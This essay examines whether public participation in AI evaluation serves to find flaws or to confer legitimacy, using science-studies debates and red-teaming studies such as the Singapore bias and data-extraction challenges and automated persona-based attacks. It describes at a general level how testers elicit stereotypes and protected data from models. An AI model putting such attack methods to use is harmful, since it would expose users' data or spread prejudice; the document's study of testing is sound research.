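# Is Public Participation in AI Evaluation About Finding Flaws or About Legitimacy?

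## Public testing of AI and the two reasons for it

Public evaluation of artificial intelligence is the practice of asking people outside a developer to test an AI system, judge its answers, or discuss how it should behave. For example, a hacker might make a language model break its own rules and be paid for reporting the failure, or a group of citizens chosen by lottery might meet to discuss how AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, should behave. The hacker's report is equally useful whoever wrote it, while the citizens' opinions matter largely because of how they were chosen.

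Organisers give two reasons for inviting the public to test AI. One is that outsiders find flaws that developers miss. The other is that a technology that governs many people's lives becomes more legitimate when those people have a say in it. Organisers often give both reasons, which are compatible but call for different participants and different tasks.

### What happens at a public evaluation event

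An evaluation is an organised attempt to find out what an AI system does, how well it does it and what harm it may cause. Developers run many evaluations themselves, but in a public evaluation event, people outside the developer do the testing or judging. General-purpose models have made outside help more attractive. The maker of a spam filter can check it on its one job, whereas a chatbot takes any request a user can put into words. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has described the result for developers: "you build once but have to evaluate everywhere".

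Much public testing is red teaming, a computer security term for deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave to learn where it does. The tester types a request, called a prompt, reads the output, and saves both if the output is bad. Someone then has to decide which submissions count as valid findings, a step called adjudication. A flaw here means behaviour outside a system's stated intent and scope. Adjudication is difficult because people can dispute both whether an output meets that definition and whether the developer stated the right intent.

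Suppose a tester gets a health chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose of a children's medicine. The tester's report shows that the failure can happen, but not its prevalence, meaning how often it occurs in a defined kind of use, such as ordinary questions from parents. Even many such reports don't establish the test's coverage, which is the share of the system's possible flaws that the test had a real chance of revealing. If every tester wrote in English, the test could not have revealed failures in Urdu, so the lack of reports about them is not evidence that they don't exist.

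### Who "the public" is

Organisers use the word "public" for at least four kinds of people. The first is volunteers who answer an open call, as in Adversarial Nibbler, a challenge launched in July 2023 to collect failures of image generators. Because these volunteers select themselves, they may differ from everyone else in skill, free time and opinions. The second is communities that a system is likely to affect. In February 2024, organisers in Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, held what they called a purple-teaming event, which combined attempts to break AI models with exploration of their uses in areas of Black life. The third is specialists invited for their knowledge of a subject such as elections or medicine. The fourth is people sampled at random, usually to form a mini-public, which is a small group, generally chosen by lot, that resembles a population and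 deliberates on its behalf or for its benefit.

Many events called "public" admit mainly experts. The AI Democracy Projects, which in January 2024 tested how five leading models handled election misinformation, relied on experts by design. The best-known public red-teaming event, in 2023, took place at DEF CON, the world's largest annual computer security conference. Someone from outside the developer may still be an expert. This isn't a problem for finding flaws, since a person who runs elections will notice a wrong registration deadline that most voters would miss. It matters much more if the sponsor then says that "the public" has approved something.

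In *Remaking Participation in Science and Democracy*, Chilvers and Kearnes (2019) make the more radical argument that people become a particular public through the way organisers bring them together. They criticise treating the public as a group that already exists, with opinions ready to be sampled. One need not accept the whole theory to apply it to AI testing. A woman who hunts for bugs to climb a scoreboard will probably say different things when she joins a facilitated discussion as a citizen.

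### The two goals and their older names

The epistemic value of participation is what it adds to knowledge, which in AI evaluation mostly means knowledge of flaws. Legitimacy is the rightfulness of a decision, or of the power behind it, whether or not people believe in it. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision was rightly made, and surveys can measure it. A company could raise perceived legitimacy with a well-publicised event that had no effect on its plans, without changing its right to make the decision.

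Scholars of environmental policy drew similar distinctions long before chatbots were red-teamed. Many people worry more about a hazardous waste site in their neighbourhood than about radon gas in their own homes, although the radon is more dangerous. The political scientist Daniel Fiorino (1989) argued that these people are not foolish, because they are using criteria that a risk analyst's calculations leave out, such as what a decision does to a community.

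In 1990 Fiorino set out three arguments for lay participation in such decisions, and his labels remained in use. The substantive argument is that lay judgements about risk can be as sound as those of experts, so decisions improve when they draw on both. The normative argument is that government by technicians is incompatible with democratic ideals. The instrumental argument is that participation makes decisions more legitimate and leads to better results. Later authors narrowed the instrumental argument. *Inserting the Public into Science* (2005), for instance, defines the instrumental test as whether participation made the final decision "more acceptable in practice".

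The substantive rationale is the argument for finding flaws, and the normative rationale is the argument from legitimacy. Acceptance is a separate aim from both. Everyone may accept a decision because nobody understood it, and an excellent decision can provoke a revolt. In the terms above, the narrowed instrumental rationale aims at perceived legitimacy.

Stirling (2008), in *"Opening up" and "closing down"*, applied the same three labels to the appraisal of technology, the stage at which people weigh options before anyone commits to one. Stirling argued that expert analysis and public participation are equally open to instrumental framing, in which the appraisal serves to justify a commitment. For example, a sponsor can choose the consultant who does the analysis or the question put to a citizens' panel. Stirling wanted either method to open up the choice of commitments rather than close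 it down.

That warning applies to participatory technology assessment, an older practice from which AI companies have borrowed. In it, laypeople or stakeholders hold organised discussions about a technology to inform policy. In one form, the consensus conference, a lay panel questions experts and writes a joint report. Whether the report makes a difference depends on uptake, meaning what the responsible body does with the results, including the reasons it gives for rejecting them.

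### How far should participation extend?

Sociologists of science had the sharpest dispute over the two goals. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) starts from a dilemma. A government risks paralysis if it sends technical questions to the widest possible democratic process, and popular opposition if it follows the best expert advice. It also cannot wait for scientists to agree, because politics moves faster than scientific consensus.

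According to Collins and Evans, research on science had passed through two waves. In the 1950s and 1960s, scholars mostly explained why science succeeded and assumed that decisions should be made from the top down. From the early 1970s, a second wave described science as a social activity and showed that people without credentials often know things that matter. Collins and Evans thought this second wave had solved what they called the problem of legitimacy, by showing that technical decisions can and should rest on more than a core of certified experts. But it had created the problem of extension, which is how far participation should reach beyond those experts. They feared that without an answer, the difference between knowing something and having a right to vote on it would disappear.

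Collins and Evans used experience to decide who counts as an expert. They rejected the phrase "lay expertise" as a contradiction in terms and wrote instead of experience-based experts, people with specialist knowledge but no certificate. The standard example is the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, where the government restricted the sale of sheep because of fallout from the Chernobyl accident. The farmers knew things about the hills and their animals that the government's scientists did not. Collins and Evans held that this knowledge made the farmers experts without qualifying the rest of the population. They insisted that such people are found in small specialist groups rather than spread evenly through society. The theory therefore recommends more public involvement in some cases and less in others.

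This is a good description of what a flaw-finding event needs. It needs people such as nurses, election clerks and those who have spent a year tricking chatbots for fun, and doesn't particularly need a cross-section of the country. The theory fits AI awkwardly in one respect. Collins and Evans left out abilities that everyone has, such as speaking a language and understanding a social situation, because counting them would make everyone an expert and bring back the problem of extension. But language and social understanding are a large part of what people test in a chatbot, and almost any adult can notice that an answer is patronising.

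Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, published a critical comment the following year, *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003). She noted that American law already requires every federal agency to give notice of its proposed rules and ask for comments. People have this right whether or not they have special knowledge, so it is hard to fit into a scheme that admits them by expertise. In another article of that period, *Technologies of Humility*, Jasanoff argued that governments should rethink the relations between decision-makers, experts and citizens. The first item on her list of things to examine was framing, or how a problem is defined. Together, the two pieces amount to an objection to the starting point of Collins and Evans, because experts, with or without certificates, answer questions, and somebody must have the standing to dispute the question itself.

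The sociologist Brian Wynne, whose study had made the Cumbrian farmers famous, made the same point in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?* (2008). He wrote that people who resist expert advice are often disputing what the issue is, and that he had never meant to argue about how much laypeople know. Calling a controversy over a new technology a "risk issue" assumes that risk is all that worries people, so anyone who still objects after hearing the risk figures looks ignorant. Wynne described one farmer who suspected that the nearby Sellafield nuclear plant, as well as Chernobyl, had contaminated the land. The farmer's brother worked at Sellafield, and the farmer knew that believing the suspicion meant damaging ties he valued, a conflict that a better briefing on radioactive caesium would not have settled.

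Collins and Evans replied in 2003, and Evans and Plows later set out their side's position more fully in *Discriminating Citizens*. They argued that a decision about technology has a technical phase and a political one. The technical phase aims at reliable knowledge, so people qualify to take part by having relevant expertise, whether they are scientists or activists. In the political phase, people take part as citizens to decide what to do. Evans and Plows treated ignorance as an asset in this phase, because someone who has never engaged with the subject is aligned with neither the scientists nor the campaigners and so can speak for the silent majority after hearing the evidence. They accepted that framing matters but placed it in the political phase. They thought both aims desirable but doubted that the same forum, or the same people, could achieve them.

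Evans and Plows used the example of GM Nation?, a debate on genetically modified crops that the British government sponsored in 2003. Around 670 public meetings drew a largely self-selected crowd, most of whom were already engaged in the controversy. The organisers also recruited 77 people to match set demographic criteria and put them into ten discussion groups, whose views differed from those at the open meetings. Evans and Plows argued that whether the self-selection was a fault depends on the meetings' purpose. They considered the open meetings a poor way to learn what ordinary people thought but a fine platform for experts of various kinds to put their case, although somebody would still have had to weigh the competing claims afterwards.

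Wynne did not accept that the phases can be separated so neatly, because in practice scientific and political questions shape one another and the result is then presented to the public as pure science. Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2025) were still answering critics more than twenty years later, though by then they could list points of agreement, including that values enter into scientific practice and that policy is a job for policymakers.

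In AI evaluation, each side seems right about a different stage. Once everyone agrees on what would count as a failure, Collins and Evans seem right that a tester's knowledge matters far more than how typical she is. The other side seems right about the earlier stage, when people are still deciding what counts. If a company gives testers a list of ten harms to look for, it has already made that decision for them, and a harm missing from the list may never be considered. Brown (2015), in *Politicizing science*, adds that the whole debate focused on how far participation should extend and neglected what kind of activity it should be. That neglect would cause problems in AI evaluation, because people use "participation" for breaking a model, rating its answers and setting rules for it, which are very different activities.

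### Lippmann, Dewey and the red-teamers

The question of what a public is good for is older still. In the 1920s Walter Lippmann, an American journalist who had written propaganda in the First World War, concluded that modern life had become too complicated for textbook self-government. "I cannot find time to do what is expected of me", he wrote of his own duties as a citizen. He thought the public could support officials or withdraw its support, but that it was best to leave the substance of policy to people who understood it.

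The philosopher John Dewey replied in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that experts who never hear from ordinary people about their needs will end up governing in the interests of a few, even if they mean well. He thought a society has many publics rather than one with a single interest. Each forms when people discover that some problem affects them, and the hard part of democracy is helping these people recognise one another and say what they want. In his view, they need only be able to judge what other people's findings mean for their common concerns, not do the research themselves.

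Neither man gave the public the task of investigating. The public has a larger role in an open red-teaming event than Dewey gave it, because amateurs there find the facts as well as judge them.

Researchers who observed the 2023 event at DEF CON took up this old dispute and interviewed 28 people involved in AI red teaming as professionals, amateurs or educators. These practitioners usually had one of two roles in mind for the public. The researchers called the first instrumental public feedback, by analogy with laboratory instruments, because people's reports are used to measure and improve a system. They called the second deliberative public feedback, meaning discussion that is itself part of public oversight, which could hardly be public without it. The two also work at different scales. Instrumental feedback narrows diffuse worries into something an engineer can use, such as a dataset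 or the rate at which a model refuses harmless requests, while deliberative feedback broadens one bad answer into an argument about who should be accountable for it.

Under this scheme, Adversarial Nibbler was instrumental, the Greenwood event was deliberative, and DEF CON was a hybrid. The views expressed in the interviews fit the scheme less neatly. One specialist in AI risk, who had helped to organise a community event, thought that the public does not care about the details of design and that "they just want to be protected", a view close to Lippmann's. A community college student liked the idea of shifting power towards communities like her own but suspected that the companies were there to harvest data. An industry practitioner said that outsiders do not know how clicks on chatbots' thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons feed into retraining. Someone who attended the Greenwood event found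 the material far too advanced for a room of beginners, which suggests that a deliberative event can fail from lack of preparation as easily as a technical one. The 28 interviews are good evidence of how people close to the practice think about it, but they do not show that either kind of feedback works.

The distinction between instrumental and deliberative feedback also doesn't match the one between finding flaws and gaining legitimacy. The researchers class the AI companies' experiments in letting the public help write rules for models as instrumental, because the companies use the input to adjust a product. Yet a company that asks citizens which rules its model should follow hopes, at least in part, to gain a better claim to have chosen the rules rightly, and it is not looking for bugs.

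The word "instrumental" is confusing here because it has two meanings. Stirling uses it, with some suspicion, for participation that serves ends the sponsor already has, such as getting a decision accepted. In the red-teaming study, the word is approving and means that participation helps improve the system. A single event could be instrumental in one sense and not in the other, so it is safer to say "finding flaws" or "winning acceptance" instead.

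### Which goal would fail?

Organisers tend to cite both finding flaws and legitimacy as aims, so stated aims are a poor guide to what an event is for. It is more reliable to imagine the event without one of its features and ask which goal it would then fail to meet.

Choosing the members of a citizens' panel on AI by lottery serves legitimacy. If the organisers used an open call instead, the panel might well notice more flaws, because enthusiasts would turn up, but the organisers could no longer claim that it resembles the population. By contrast, a red-teaming contest's rule that reports must include the exact prompt serves to find flaws, because it lets someone else reproduce the failure. Without that rule, the developer would receive only anecdotes, though participants would have as much of a say as before.

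Other features are harder to assign to one goal. If a developer reads every report and repairs the model but never replies, the testing has succeeded in finding flaws but has not shown that people had a say, because none of them can tell whether their reports counted. If participants have no part in deciding what a flaw is, both goals suffer, because harms that the developer never thought of go unreported and the people who bear them have no say in what counts as harm.

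## How public testers find flaws that developers miss

To find a flaw, a tester has to think of a situation in which the system might fail, make it fail there, and recognise the failure. A tester who never thinks to ask a chatbot about wild mushrooms won't learn that its advice on them is bad, and one who asks but knows nothing about fungi may not notice.

It is easy to underrate how much recognizing a flaw depends on what the tester already knows. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) mentions foraging guides on Amazon, suspected of being written by AI, that told readers to identify mushrooms by smell or taste. Foraging experts consider this method life-threatening, but nothing in the wording would alert a tester who didn't already know it was dangerous.

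Thinking of the right situations to test is also hard, even for people who are trying to find flaws. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 4,000 conversations from each of several sources, including the 2023 event at DEF CON and conversations that ordinary chatbot users had flagged as bad. They used software to group them by topic. Requests for advice and recommendations made up 30% of the conversations that users had flagged but only 0.4% of those from DEF CON, where testers more often tried to extract passwords and personal data. The comparison is rough, because the systems differed and the software may have grouped conversations partly by style. Still, it suggests that people who set out to break a chatbot spend little time on the topics where ordinary users run into trouble.

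### The chance that somebody finds it

Let p be the probability that one tester gets through all three steps for a particular flaw. That tester misses the flaw with probability 1 − p. If n testers work independently, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The value of p is the product of three rates. If one tester in five thinks of the situation, half of those testers trigger the failure, and 40% of those who trigger it recognise it, then p is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 4%. Doubling any of these rates doubles p. If any is zero, p is zero, and adding testers of the same kind doesn't help.

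Suppose a chatbot has a flaw that only speakers of a certain language can find. If 2% of people speak that language, and each speaker who tests the chatbot has a 10% chance of finding the flaw, then a tester picked at random has a 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2% chance. The probability that 1,000 random testers find the flaw is 1 − 0.998^1000, or 86.5%. For fifty recruited speakers, it is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%. Matching that would take about 2,630 random testers. A developer with no speakers on its staff has no chance of finding the flaw, however many people it employs.

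So the right kind of difference between testers can matter more than their number. This depends on the flaw, though. If everyone had the same 0.2% chance of finding it, fifty people would succeed less than 10% of the time, and the organisers should invite as many people as they can. Recruiting speakers of a language also requires somebody to suspect a flaw in that language. The thousand random testers would have the same 86.5% chance of finding a similar flaw in each other language that 2% of people speak, including languages the organisers had never considered, whereas the fifty recruits cover only one.

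Assuming that attempts are independent also tends to overstate how much large events can find. If a trick spreads round the room and a hundred people try it, that is closer to one attempt than to a hundred. Where testers come from matters too. In *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), researchers who designed AI auditing tools with educators in Hawai'i noted that practitioners usually find user testers through crowdwork platforms, which may not produce the best results. Such platforms are a cheap way to increase the number of testers (n), but they do nothing in particular to increase each tester's chance of finding a flaw (p).

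### What the sheep farmers knew

The Cumbrian sheep farmers, whose case Wynne debated with Collins and Evans, were right about some things but not others.

In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto the hills of northern England. Wynne recounts in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) that scientists and politicians first dismissed any effects as negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, expecting the ban to last three weeks. Nisbet explains in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (2026) that a lamb loses about half of its caesium every twelve days. Samples of lamb taken in May had measured 1,500 becquerels (a unit of radioactivity) per kilogram, and the limit was 1,000, so three weeks seemed more than enough.

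The calculation was correct for lambs eating clean grass, but these lambs were grazing on contaminated grass. Scientists had studied caesium in lowland clay soils, which bind it chemically and keep it out of plants. The hills have acid peat, in which caesium stays mobile, so roots took it up and the lambs kept eating it. In July the government made the restrictions indefinite, and it lifted the last of them on 1 June 2012.

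Scientists, not farmers, discovered the mistake about the soil over the following two years, when contamination stayed high and they had to explain why. Some ecologists told Wynne's team that they had known all along and that the government had ignored them. The farmers caught mistakes about sheep. Officials advised them to keep their lambs on the cleaner grass in the valleys until caesium levels fell. Every hill farmer knew how little valley grass there was, and one said that it would be "reduced to a desert in days".

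The clearest case was an experiment with bentonite, a mineral that scientists hoped would lock up the caesium when spread on the ground. They spread different amounts on fenced plots and measured the sheep in each plot at intervals. The farmers objected that these sheep were used to roaming open hills and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them and later quietly abandoned the trial for that reason. The farmers foresaw the failure because they knew how hill sheep behave, which the scientists did not, even though their experimental design was otherwise sound.

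The farmers' suspicion of the nearby Sellafield nuclear plant is harder to judge. Scientists said the ratio of two forms of caesium showed that the fallout came from Chernobyl. The ratio was about two to one in fresh fallout and about ten to one in material from Sellafield. Officials later admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including nuclear weapons tests and a 1957 fire at the Sellafield site. The farmers were therefore right to doubt the official account, but some of their reasons were weak. For example, they pointed out that steam from the plant's cooling towers hit the hills where contamination was highest. Wynne is kinder to this argument, noting that scientists also recognised that low cloud can leave heavy deposits. Even so, the farmers' experience with sheep gave them much less authority about isotopes than about fences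 and grazing.

In *Virtual diversity*, Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024) doubt that a demographically varied group would have helped to bring in such people in advance. They imagine a Britain in which sheep farmers enter science in proportion to their numbers. Even then, the chance that one of them would be among the few scientists working on the Cumbrian fallout would be tiny. They think scientists should usually go to the farmers instead and learn enough about their work to speak for it, although they admit that a superficial chat can easily be mistaken for such learning.

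They make an exception for knowledge that almost everyone in a group shares. When women entered primatology, for example, they began to study female animals and species that men had neglected, and the science changed. The same distinction can guide recruitment for AI tests. Recruiting by language works because nearly every speaker can tell when a chatbot mangles their language. But few people know what it is like to manage a particular rare disease, so organisers have to look for them one by one.

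### Galaxies and majority votes

Citizen science, in which volunteers carry out part of a research project, mostly relies on common abilities. In 2007, astronomers launched Galaxy Zoo, which asked people on the internet to sort photographs of galaxies by shape. About 100,000 volunteers made more than 40 million classifications of nearly a million galaxies. Chris Lintott and colleagues reported in 2008 that the results were consistent with professional astronomers' classifications of subsets of the same galaxies.

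Amateurs can do this well because a majority vote is more reliable than one person's judgment. Suppose three volunteers, working independently, each classify a galaxy correctly 80% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With five volunteers, it is right 94.2% of the time.

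Combining volunteers' answers works only if they are right more often than wrong. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than asking one person. Their mistakes must also be independent. Galaxy Zoo volunteers reported more spiral galaxies turning anticlockwise than clockwise. When the astronomers showed them mirror images, the preference for anticlockwise remained, so it came from the volunteers rather than the galaxies. Collecting more votes would not have removed this shared bias. Finally, the question must have a correct answer. A galaxy's shape doesn't depend on who is looking, but people can disagree about whether a chatbot's joke is demeaning without any of them being mistaken.

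Voting is also the wrong way to find something new. If one of three raters sees an insult that the other two don't understand, the majority vote will be that there was no insult. Galaxy Zoo's most famous find came from a single volunteer, a Dutch schoolteacher named Hanny van Arkel, who noticed a glowing blob near one of the galaxies. None of the buttons fitted it, so she asked about it on the project's forum, and it turned out to be a huge cloud of gas. A testing event meant to produce discoveries needs something like that forum, where a single tester can report things the form doesn't cover.

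### Two challenges in Singapore

In late 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, worked with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence to test how far language models repeat the stereotypes of nine Asian countries. The test relied heavily on local knowledge. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes the event in unusual detail.

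Before any testing, specialists in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies met online to list the prejudices that mattered in their own countries. As a starting point, IMDA gave them test questions about bias that researchers had written for American English speakers. The Indian specialists ranked caste first, which was not a category in the American questions. The Vietnamese specialists said that prejudice about age in Vietnam often works against the young.

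Fifty-four of these specialists then came to Singapore and spent half a day testing models from Anthropic, Meta, Cohere and AI Singapore, without knowing which was which. The organisers told them to write as ordinary users would and not to use hackers' tricks. One tester asked for a conversation in a prison canteen between three Singaporean men convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model named the gambler Kok Wei, the drunk Siva and the drug user Razif. A reader in Ohio would probably see nothing wrong, but a Singaporean would recognise the names as Chinese, Indian and Malay, and see that each man has the vice that local prejudice assigns to his ethnic group.

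In December, 308 people from seven countries took part in an online round. In both rounds, trained annotators decided which submissions to accept.

| | Invited experts, in person | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54 | 308 |
| Submissions | 2,209 | 3,104 |
| Accepted findings | 1,335 | 1,887 |
| Share of submissions accepted | 60.4% | 60.8% |
| Accepted findings per person | 24.7 | 6.1 |

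IMDA reports about 30 findings per expert, but 1,335 findings from 54 experts is 24.7 each, which is still four times the online figure. Annotators accepted almost the same share of submissions from both groups, but the experts submitted more, about 41 each against 10. The experts worked in a room together, with training and a fixed session, while the online participants could log in whenever they liked over twelve days and may have stayed for only ten minutes. The numbers therefore don't show whether expertise helped people find more flaws per hour.

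IMDA reports that 86.1% of the accepted findings from the in-person round took only one prompt, and concludes that bias is easy to bring out in everyday use. That may well be true, but the figure needs to be read with care because the scoring encouraged testers to use few prompts. A finding earned three points if it took one prompt, two points if it took two and one point if it took three, because the organisers wanted short examples to build later tests from.

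IMDA also reports that 69.4% of accepted findings were in regional languages and 30.6% in English. But testers submitted more in regional languages, 1,380 against 829, so regional languages would have supplied 62.5% of the findings even if annotators had accepted the same share of each. The acceptance rates, 67.2% for regional languages and 49.2% for English, are better evidence. However, IMDA's own staff and affiliates scored the English submissions while an annotator from each country scored the others, and the two groups may have differed in strictness. The testers' fluency probably affected the rates too. IMDA acknowledges several of these difficulties and calls the results indicative.

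Some accepted findings may not have been bias. IMDA suspects that when a question forces a model to choose which of two groups is more criminal, the model may just pick the one named first. Swapping the order would show whether it does, but the challenge did not include that check. The challenge also did not compare its findings with the developers' own tests, so it can't show how many of these failures the companies already knew about. It does show that people with local knowledge could find hundreds of failures in half a day, in models that were already available.

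In a second challenge, described in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tried to get simulated AI applications to reveal protected data. IMDA initially observed that simple requests sometimes worked, the same request could fail once and succeed the next time, and protection varied between languages. In one example, which may not be typical, extracting the data took just over an hour in English and no time at all in Khmer. IMDA said it would publish a full report later in 2026.

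Failures were easy to recognise in the 2026 task. A tester either obtained the secret or did not, and nobody needed to know anything about Cambodian society to tell which. Speaking Khmer helped testers trigger the failure. In the prison canteen example, the request was ordinary, and the hard part was seeing what was wrong with the answer. Organisers in both years wanted people who spoke regional languages, but for different reasons.

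### Testing for prejudice against oneself

Some flaws are most visible to the people they hurt. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, studied this in South Korea, where many people assume that graduates of universities outside Seoul are less able. A derogatory word for these universities is *jibangdae*. The prejudice is easy to defend as a judgement of merit, so outsiders can easily overlook it.

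The researchers recruited 20 students and graduates of these universities, gave them a short training session and asked them to spend 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to express the stereotype. Participants each chose a model they already knew, usually ChatGPT, and rated its answers for harm. Together they made 82 attempts, of which they judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous.

Many participants drew on their own lives. One man who worked as a tutor had heard that parents in competitive neighbourhoods want tutors from famous universities, so he asked the chatbot to imagine what such a parent says on the phone after the interview. The model added details he hadn't asked for, including that the tutor looked shabby and lacked confidence. Participants marked crude insults as harmful, but the most common problem, found in 35 answers, was an unstated assumption that people from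 regional universities are inferior. In another 27 answers, the model described discrimination as a fact of life without criticising it. Participants also objected when it advised victims to overcome discrimination by their own efforts. A developer checking for offensive language would probably pass most of these answers.

The researchers gave participants psychological questionnaires before and after the task. Distress rose sharply, by slightly more than one standard deviation of the individual changes, and negative feelings rose by about as much. Participants also became more conscious of stigma and thought less of their own group, although the second result only just reached statistical significance. Their regard for themselves as individuals didn't change measurably. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One participant said an insult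 from a chatbot was hard to dismiss because "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me".

Participants also described pride in a successful attack and a sense of protecting others like them, and 14 said that 45 minutes was too short. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the insults from that of 45 minutes of demanding work, and it didn't track participants' mood over the following weeks. It may also understate the risk at events with fewer protections, such as an open call on the internet where nobody has paid for them. The researchers had turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, watched for distress throughout and offered a guided meditation afterwards.

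Kim and colleagues could not tell whether it mattered that the testers were themselves targets of the prejudice, because they didn't ask graduates of Seoul's universities to do the same task and the participants judged their own successes. Weidinger and colleagues did compare targets with other people, for race and gender in English. They assigned about half of the attacks on each group to members of that group and half to other people. Members were not significantly better at making the model misbehave. But when people judged the finished conversations, annotators from the targeted group said that the model had broken the rules in 45% of cases, against 39% for other annotators. (The paper also gives the second figure as 30% in one place, but 39% fits its breakdown better.) The gap was clear for hate speech, at 50% against 41%, but too small to be sure of for stereotypes.

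This suggests that personal experience of a prejudice helps people recognise harm more than it helps them provoke it. Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect allusions and to supposedly flattering stereotypes. But the instructions had already told every attacker which group to target and which rule to break, so half the work of thinking of a situation was done for them. The Korean tutor's advantage may have been in that work. A higher rate of objections also does not necessarily mean greater accuracy, because objections cannot be checked against evidence in the way that a description of a galaxy can be checked against a photograph.

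### People and automated testers

Software is the obvious alternative to public testing. One language model can write hostile prompts continuously while another judges the answers, which spares people distressing work. Automation also makes n, the number of attempts in the formula, very large. A program with a 0.05% chance of success per attempt has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 independent attempts.

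Software has done well in direct comparisons with people. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 security puzzles involving language models. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. On some puzzles that called for creative reasoning, successful manual solutions came about five times faster than automated ones. Only 5.2% of users automated their attacks, and they were probably more skilled than the rest, which may explain part of the gap in success rates. The researchers also work for a security firm, Dreadnode. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that such comparisons are awkward because human attackers range from experts to beginners and programs often make orders of magnitude more attempts.

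A more basic limit of the puzzles is that somebody had already decided what counted as a solution. The contest therefore mostly measured how well people and programs can trigger a known kind of failure. It provides little evidence of how well they can think of a new kind or recognise one that nobody has defined.

Researchers have tried to automate those steps too. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite hostile prompts from the point of view of invented characters, such as a political strategist or a yoga instructor. These prompts succeeded more often than those from a leading automated method without characters, and were just as varied. But the program started with up to 150 prompts from an existing collection of known harms, and another language model decided which attacks had worked. The method can therefore find new ways to produce a known harm,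 but it is less likely to find something that neither model would classify as harmful. Deng and colleagues accept that invented characters only approximate real people, and they then built a version in which human testers write the characters. The 11 practitioners who tried it found that the program's suggestions led them to ideas they would not have had alone.

People and AI agents working together may therefore find more flaws than either would alone, and Park and colleagues offer the best evidence so far. They asked 71 people to test a shopping assistant with and without help from AI agents that suggested scenarios, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. With help, the average success rate of their attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and each person explored a wider range of attacks, though the suggestions sometimes steered them too. But when judging the assistant's answers, they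 often accepted the agents' verdicts and draft reports with few changes. If testers defer to the software about what counts as a failure, the developer won't hear about failures that only the testers would have recognized. One remedy, which Park and colleagues did not test, would be to show testers the software's verdict only after they have given their own.

Public testers also use these systems in their daily lives, which is difficult to simulate. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that existing audits can miss harms that arise from how a person uses a system that has adapted to her. An auditor using a fresh account would not see these harms, and neither would a visitor to a one-day event. This is a reason to let some testers report from their own accounts over several months.

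It is unclear how long people will remain better than models at recognizing such flaws. A current model told to look for Singaporean stereotypes might well notice the three names in the prison canteen, but none of these comparisons tested this. Somebody would still have to know that Singaporean stereotypes were worth looking for, and IMDA learned which ones mattered by asking people who live with them. Because human testers and annotators are expensive, IMDA now hopes to automate more of its testing and build the new tests from what the participants found. Once a Singaporean has explained what is wrong with the names, a program can make the same request a thousand times and count how often the pattern returns.

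## How participation can make a decision legitimate

Testers can show a company how its chatbot behaves, but not always how it should behave. Suppose a chatbot answers teenagers' questions about contraception without suggesting that they talk to a parent. Some testers will report this as a flaw, while others would report a chatbot that kept telling frightened teenagers to talk to a parent. More testing won't settle which group is right, so someone has to decide, and the decision will affect millions of families.

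Legitimacy concerns whether anybody has the right to make that decision. A survey can measure only perceived legitimacy, meaning whether the families believe somebody has that right.

Organisations that promote participation often don't distinguish legitimacy from trust. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists 16 organisations that encourage companies to involve stakeholders partly because it should increase the public's understanding and trust. One of them, the research institute Data & Society, writes that participation "adds legitimacy to decisions because people trust processes they understand and influence". Participation may increase trust in this way, but that doesn't show that the trust is deserved.

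Philosophers also distinguish legitimacy from authority. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund uses "legitimacy" for whether it is permissible to enforce a decision and "authority" for whether other people have a duty to obey it. A company that writes rules for its chatbot seldom asks anyone to obey them. It builds the rules into the product, and users get the resulting answers. For AI companies, the more pressing question is therefore usually whether they may impose the rules.

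### Routes from taking part to legitimacy

Political scientists sort the sources of legitimacy by where they arise in decision-making. In work on the European Union in 1999, Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which a decision has when it follows from what the people want, from output legitimacy, which it has when it serves them well. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which depends on the quality of the process in between, such as whether officials work openly and answer for what they do. In the contraception case, input legitimacy depends on whether families had a say, throughput legitimacy on how the company handled the decision, and output legitimacy on whether the rule is good for teenagers.

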